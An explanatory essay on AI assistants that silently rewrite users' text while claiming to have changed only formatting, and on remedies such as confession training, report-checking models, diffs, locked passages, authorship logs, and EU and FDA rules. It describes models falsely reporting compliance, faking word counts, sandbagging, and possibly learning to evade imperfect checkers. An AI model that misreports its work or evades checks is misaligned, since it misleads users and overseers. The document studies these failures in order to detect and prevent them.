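*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classified the final reports of agents that had broken a rule while persisting with a task in a realistic office setting. In 12 of 20 cases, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, though they had only ten and five cases. Many other reports described the action without calling it a violation. Models that broke the rules more often also tended to disclose it less often.

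OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to give honest reports in a second output, called a "confession", after the main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation cannot lower the reward for the main answer, so hiding it earns no extra reward.

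One example resembles a false report by an assistant. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one, as if it had counted. In its confession, the model wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words and that it had failed to follow the instruction.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

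A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compares a model before and after a newer version of the training. After training, the model was more likely to state that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well.

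Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward, because a model that broke a rule can point to the evidence and a judge can quickly confirm it. This argument is more convincing for admissions than for denials. A judge that reads "I changed only the formatting" has to search the whole document to verify it, and a model that can predict what the judge will miss may do better by lying. For document edits, the company could simply give the judge a diff during training, which would make false denials easy to catch.

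OpenAI found that confessions usually failed when the model was confused or hadn't realised it had made a mistake, so an assistant that loses track of its edits would probably not confess to them. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about what people ask and not mention what nobody thought to ask. A confession also comes after the substitution has happened, and OpenAI presents confessions as a way to monitor models, not to prevent what they do.

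### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can check the assistant's report against a log of what the assistant did. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, called FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a coding agent's report, compares each with the log and gives its evidence. Its instructions draw on patterns the researchers found in earlier false reports, such as treating a passed test as proof that the whole product works. The baseline was the same model, given the same log and a short request to find unfaithful claims.

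Yang and colleagues tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags, or its detection rate).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98% on unfaithful claims, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.06%. The baseline scored 80.42%.

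Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, although only about one claim in five was unfaithful. A checker that called every claim faithful would be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%, the average of 0% for unfaithful claims and about 89% for faithful ones.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
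| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 93.1% |
| Baseline | 59.7% | 4.2% | 80.4% |

In one case, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll" when the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim and the baseline did not. But FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation had created a file, because nobody had checked that the file was there, even though such installations normally create it.

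The results are good, but the checker's designers also labelled the claims, and they used sessions from SWE-chat for both the design and the test. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect checker could teach them to evade it. For substitution, the main limit is that FaithDetector checks only what a report claims. It could catch a false claim such as "I changed only the formatting", but if an assistant rewrites a paragraph and just says "Your report is ready", it has made no claim about its edits that FaithDetector could check.

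#### Comparing the two versions

A second model could instead compare the original with the returned document. This works much better for added text than for missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three models with F1 scores of nearly 99.5% at identifying lines inserted into poems scored only about 30% to 74% on missing lines. They also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single deleted qualification may be especially hard for them to catch.

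The models date from early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But an ordinary diff program finds every missing line almost instantly. Fu and colleagues also raised the models' scores by 35.7% on average by marking where each line had been removed. It therefore makes sense to compute the diff first and ask the model only how the marked changes affect the meaning.

A diff helps less when the assistant has reworded everything, because it marks nearly all of the text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a similar problem with medical notes, which share few exact phrases with the conversations they summarise. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether AI judges rated the faulty note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but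 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

Rewording the instructions and having judges vote did not solve this. Having the model list the facts in the conversation and look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of the others. A cheaper version caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both did badly when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

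The same method could supplement a diff. For a heavily rewritten paragraph, a model would list the claims in the user's original and check whether each one is still in the rewrite. But at these detection rates it would miss most omissions, so a user who cares about the paragraph should read both versions.

### Records of authorship and locked passages

A diff compares two versions of a document, but a user and an assistant may pass the document back and forth many times. An authorship record tracks where each passage came from throughout that process. InkSync's audit view is a simple example, which keeps text from the AI highlighted long after the user has accepted it. Such a record would help people who, like the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, can't remember a week later which sentences were theirs.

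*IRIS* (2026) describes a more detailed history of a writer's own revisions. It shades each passage according to how often it has changed, and shows earlier versions when the writer hovers over it. If an editor kept such a record of an assistant's work, a rewritten paragraph in a report sent for formatting would be shaded and the unchanged paragraphs around it would not. However, IRIS treats cutting and pasting as a deletion and an insertion, so a passage loses its history when it moves. Text that a user copies into a chatbot and back would also have no history, because the record covers only changes made inside the editor.

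If software locks a passage, the AI cannot replace it. TreeWriter partly does this by dividing a document into parts and limiting the AI's edits to the part the user selects. A user could also lock quotations, figures and conclusions before asking the AI to edit the rest. The AI could still change what a locked sentence implies by rewriting the sentences around it.

For pure formatting jobs, the assistant could return only instructions, such as "make line 12 a heading", and the software would apply them to the user's saved text. The assistant couldn't change the wording, so the user would only need to check the layout. This isn't possible when the user wants help with the wording, which is where a diff is most useful.

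### How the methods compare

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that new interfaces for checking AI output have often helped people detect errors, but researchers know little about why and how everyday users check. Checking methods also differ in what the user must still trust without checking.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Who or what the user must trust |
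|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | Every changed word | Whether a change matters, and any change the user skips | The software that saved the original and compared the versions |
| Warning on new information | Additions that the model flags | Deletions and unflagged changes | The model that sets the flags |
| Change report | Changes the assistant mentions | Changes it leaves out or misdescribes | The assistant |
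| Confession | Violations the model recognises | Mistakes it is unaware of, and things nobody asks about | The assistant and its training |
| Authorship record | Where each passage came from | Work outside the editor, and sometimes moved text | The editor that keeps the record |
| Locked passages | Any attempt to change the locked text | Changes to the text around it | The software that enforces the lock |
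| Second model checking the report | False statements about the work | Changes the report doesn't mention | The second model and the log |
| Second model comparing the versions | Most added or altered content | Many omissions | The second model |

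## Whether assistants should be required to report what they changed

Software makers can already compute diffs, lock passages and keep authorship records, but they decide whether to offer these features. A legal requirement would take that choice away. How much it would add depends on what AI companies already ask of their models and on the companies' existing legal duties.

### What AI companies ask of their models

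OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model that translates, annotates or reformats a text "should not change any aspects of the text" beyond what the user or developer asked for. In a chat, it may tell the user that other changes seem warranted.

One example in that version is a request to add type labels to a Python function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search at 0, so it wrongly returns 0 for a list of positive numbers. In a chat, the model should leave the bug in but point it out, and report the one small edit that the labels required (0 became 0.0). If a developer has asked for only the code, the model should leave the bug in and add no comment. Nobody then gets a report of the changes unless the developer's software generates one.

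The same version told models to be forthright about their actions, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". When there was a lot to report, the model was to summarise it and offer a more detailed audit trail on request. OpenAI didn't specify whether the model or other software should produce that trail. If the model writes the trail, it can be wrong in the same ways as any other change report.

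OpenAI also defined lying as making intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withholding important information. An assistant that lost track of its edits and wrote "I changed only the formatting" would not be lying by this definition, but the user would be just as misinformed.

OpenAI has since updated the Spec at least twice, and published the current version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as built around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Honesty now includes being truthful about what the model does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, describes a rule against a model claiming to have saved or deleted something unless it knows that it has.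 This rule covers memory of past conversations, but the same reasoning applies when a model claims that it changed only the formatting.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with an earlier one and finds them similar in practice. He quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants and substitutes its own judgment. An assistant does this on a small scale when it rewrites a paragraph because it is sure the user would prefer the new one.

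The review also shows that a diff lets readers check how a change report describes the changes. OpenAI described some of its deletions as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz saw that these included whole sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and objected that neither is a matter of style. OpenAI had not hidden the deletions, but its summary reflected its own view of how much they mattered.

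Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants its model, Claude, to be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, when Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", which means doing worse work on purpose while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude does not have to give its reasons for declining part of a task.

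That passage would apply if Claude formatted half of a report, deliberately skimped on the rest and said the job was finished. It fits substitution less well, because an assistant that replaces a paragraph may be doing its best and may even have improved the text. A false statement about the replacement would come under the broader aim of avoiding deception, unless it was a mistake.

### Aims that nobody outside can enforce

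These documents state the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges in the current Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as KIberblick notes. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" and present OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow it.

OpenAI can also change the document at any time. In October, it moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects, such as deleting files or modifying documents, from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which explicit instructions can override. Mowshowitz regretted the move, but reports that, in Claude Opus's assessment, it made no functional difference. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another update on August 18, about ten weeks before the October change.

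The rules against unrequested edits and lying were already at the user level in 2025, so a business that built a letter-writing site on an OpenAI model could tell the model not to mention its rewrites. OpenAI wrote that a model should generally follow such instructions without policing the truth, but warned businesses that misleading people might violate its usage policies. Someone in Antell's position, who deals with the website and not with OpenAI, could complain, but OpenAI would decide whether to act against its own customer.

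A legal duty differs from a company's published aim because a regulator or court can demand evidence and impose a penalty. Regulators might treat a published aim as a misleading promise if the company's products plainly ignored it, but that would be hard to argue when the company has said its models do not fully meet the aim.

### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form that software can read. As adopted, the Act applied this duty from August 2, 2026. The article exempts systems to the extent that they "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

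An assistant that only formats a report seems to qualify for the exemption. It is less clear whether one that also rewrites paragraph four qualifies, because the Act defines neither "standard editing" nor "substantially alter". Even a one-word edit can reverse the advice, as when an assistant deletes "not" from "This plan may not work in winter".

It is also unclear whether the exemption depends on what a system normally does or on what it did to a particular text. Under the first reading, a grammar checker that occasionally reverses an argument stays exempt. Under the second, the provider has to compare each document before and after editing to find those whose meaning changed. The provider could avoid this by marking every document, but readers then couldn't tell from the mark which ones the system had rewritten.

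The provider first judges whether its system is exempt. National authorities can disagree, and courts can review their decisions. A large company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 50 and the EU's AI Office to encourage codes of practice, which can reduce the uncertainty.

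Even a correct mark would do little for a user whose work an assistant had replaced, because it shows that AI generated or manipulated the text but not which words changed. The mark is mainly meant to help other people recognise AI content, and the user already knows that an assistant handled the document.

### The US audit trail rule

A US rule on drug and medical device records comes closer to what a user would need. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it in 1997 for organisations that keep legally required records electronically. Under section 11.10(e) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, they must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when someone creates, modifies or deletes a record. The same section provides that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the record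 and let the FDA review and copy it.

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to reformat trial notes already in such a record, and it changes "severe rash" to "rash". Under this rule, "severe" should remain recoverable even if the assistant reports no changes and the researcher suspects none. The organisation that keeps the record is responsible for this, whichever assistant it uses.

The rule covers only records that the FDA requires, and the FDA wrote it with human operators in mind. In 2003 guidance, the FDA acknowledged concerns that some readings of its electronic records rules had raised costs far beyond what it had expected and could discourage innovation. It said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirement and recommended that organisations decide what they needed by assessing the risks. They still had to follow any other FDA rules against obscuring earlier entries.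 A rule for AI assistants could likewise require them to preserve the original but be flexible about the rest of the audit trail.

### The case for a requirement

A requirement to save the original and compute a diff would be easy to meet where the original is already a digital file. A 2,000-word statement takes about 12 kilobytes as plain text, so a million of them would fit in 12 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Programs that compare texts are free and have existed for decades.

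A diff also lets anyone check a claim such as "I changed only the formatting", even with no expertise in AI or access to the model. Without a diff, the user has to gather the evidence. In *Preserve function*, a post on the feedback site of the presentation tool Gamma, Amar complained that the tool modified text even when asked to preserve it. A member of Gamma's staff agreed that it should not, then asked whether the tool was mainly rephrasing sentences, changing the meaning, or adding and removing whole chunks, and requested a short before-and-after example. If the tool had saved the original, software could have supplied the example. This is only one complaint, but it shows how much work a user may have to do to report the problem properly.

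The third argument is that a saved original lets an auditor, a colleague or a court find the change later, even if the user doesn't notice it. Nobody has yet measured how much a diff improves detection of substitutions, and some users will ignore the diff. A saved original would also let a company count how often its assistant substitutes its own work, which it can't learn from complaints.

### Objections and answers

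People may stop reading diffs that appear all the time, as most people have with cookie notices. OpenAI raised a similar concern about its own agents in the 2025 Spec, cautioning that asking for too many confirmations "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A rule could reduce this problem by requiring a diff only when the assistant has changed something it was told to leave alone. If that happens in 2% of jobs, users would see a diff in only those jobs. But people can also become less alert when problems are rare.

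The worry that a diff shifts the blame to users is harder to answer. Once the software has displayed a change, the company can argue that the user accepted it, even if the change was one red word on page 14. Lawmakers could specify in the rule that displaying a diff does not excuse a false report. That would help users in a dispute with the company, but an employer or client may still blame the person who approved the document. Because people often approve work without close review, a rule without such a clause could leave some users worse off.

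A reporting requirement could reasonably exempt free rewriting, where a diff is of little use and most changes aren't substitutions. Many requests are mixed, such as "tighten paragraph four and leave the rest alone", and for these the software could check only the paragraphs the user wanted left alone. A request like "improve this" sets no such boundary, so a diff can't show whether the assistant went beyond what the user meant.

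Keeping originals also creates more copies of private text. A draft might name a patient or contain an accusation that its author later removed. If the user sees the diff straight away, the software can compare the versions on the user's device and then delete its copy of the original. A long-term log makes privacy harder to protect. One compromise is to store only a hash, a short code computed from the file. The code changes if any character in the file changes, so anyone who still has the original can prove that the assistant received it. But nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash, so it is useless if the original is lost.

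A small developer would have to pay for much the same compliance work as a large company, with far less revenue. Comparing plain text is easy, but a developer may also have to support spreadsheets, scanned pages and tables, secure the stored copies and document compliance. The FDA's experience suggests that compliance can cost more than regulators expect. A free standard tool would help, and so would placing any logging duty on the organisations that keep important records. Exempting small developers would be cheaper still, but their users would lose the protection, even though a substitution by a small company's assistant does just as much harm.

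A rule requiring diffs might also discourage a better safeguard. For pure formatting, software that prevents an assistant from changing the wording is safer than software that shows the user what it changed. A rule could accept either, provided the user gets the original wording back or an exact record of the differences.

### Three rules applied to a witness statement

Suppose a woman who saw a road accident writes a 2,000-word statement for an insurer. She asks the insurer's AI assistant to put the statement into a standard template without changing her wording. She wrote, "I think the van may have been going faster than the other cars." The assistant returns, "The van was going faster than the other cars," and reports that it changed only the layout. A diff that ignores capitals would show five words deleted ("I", "think", "may", "have" and "been") and one inserted ("was"). Eight months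 later, a lawyer in court asks how sure she was about the speed.

| | Diff on request | Diff by default | Retained log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software keeps | The original, for a fixed period such as 30 days | The original, until she approves the statement | Both versions, her request and the assistant's report, for as long as the insurer keeps the case file |
| What she sees before signing | Nothing, unless she asks | The deleted words and "was" | Nothing |
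| What the lawyer can find after eight months | Nothing, unless someone saved the diff | Nothing, unless someone saved the diff | Her original sentence and the false report |

#### Diff on request

This rule is the least intrusive, because the insurer only has to keep the original for a fixed period and show the user a diff if she asks. She probably won't ask, since the assistant has told her it didn't change her wording, and the new sentence still describes a fast van. If she does doubt the sentence, she can check it with one click instead of arguing with the assistant. So the rule mainly helps people who are already suspicious. The length of the period also matters, because people often have no reason to doubt a document until someone questions it.

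#### Diff by default

Under this rule, because she asked for the wording to be preserved, the software compares the words before she can sign. It has to ignore the template's headings and page numbers, or she would see a list of harmless insertions. She sees that "I think" and "may have been" are gone, next to a button that restores them.

For the check on its editing to work, the assistant must not decide whether the user asked it to preserve the text. If it misread her request as permission to edit, it would also switch off the check. A "keep my wording" box in the interface would avoid this, because ordinary software could act on it however the model interpreted her message. People who forget to tick the box would be unprotected, so a service that formats witness statements should tick it by default.

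She might still approve the new sentence because it sounds more confident, or because she doesn't see why the difference matters, but at least the choice would be hers. If the software then deleted the original, though, nobody could later tell that her first account had been more cautious.

#### Retained log

The log solves that problem. The insurer stores her original, the version the assistant returned, her request and the assistant's report, each with its date and time, where the assistant cannot edit them. Eight months later, the lawyer can see that she wrote "may have been" and that the assistant wrongly reported leaving her wording alone. An auditor could also use the log to check the insurer's other statements without reading them all. If the assistant had altered 2% of 10,000 statements, a program could compare every pair of versions and pick out the 200 for a person to review.

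However, a log alone does not stop her from signing a statement that is more certain than she was, and an insurer might act on that statement long before anyone opens the log. The log also exposes her to some risk, because if her original named a neighbour whom she then asked the assistant to leave out, the name would stay on file. The insurer should therefore store only the version she submitted for formatting, not her earlier drafts, and restrict who can open it.

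For a witness statement, the default diff and the log work well together. The diff lets the witness correct a changed sentence, and the log preserves what she first wrote. A permanent log would be excessive for a party invitation or a cover letter, where a default diff would be enough. A diff on request makes most sense when someone has asked for a rewrite, since they expect changes but may later want to recover a sentence.
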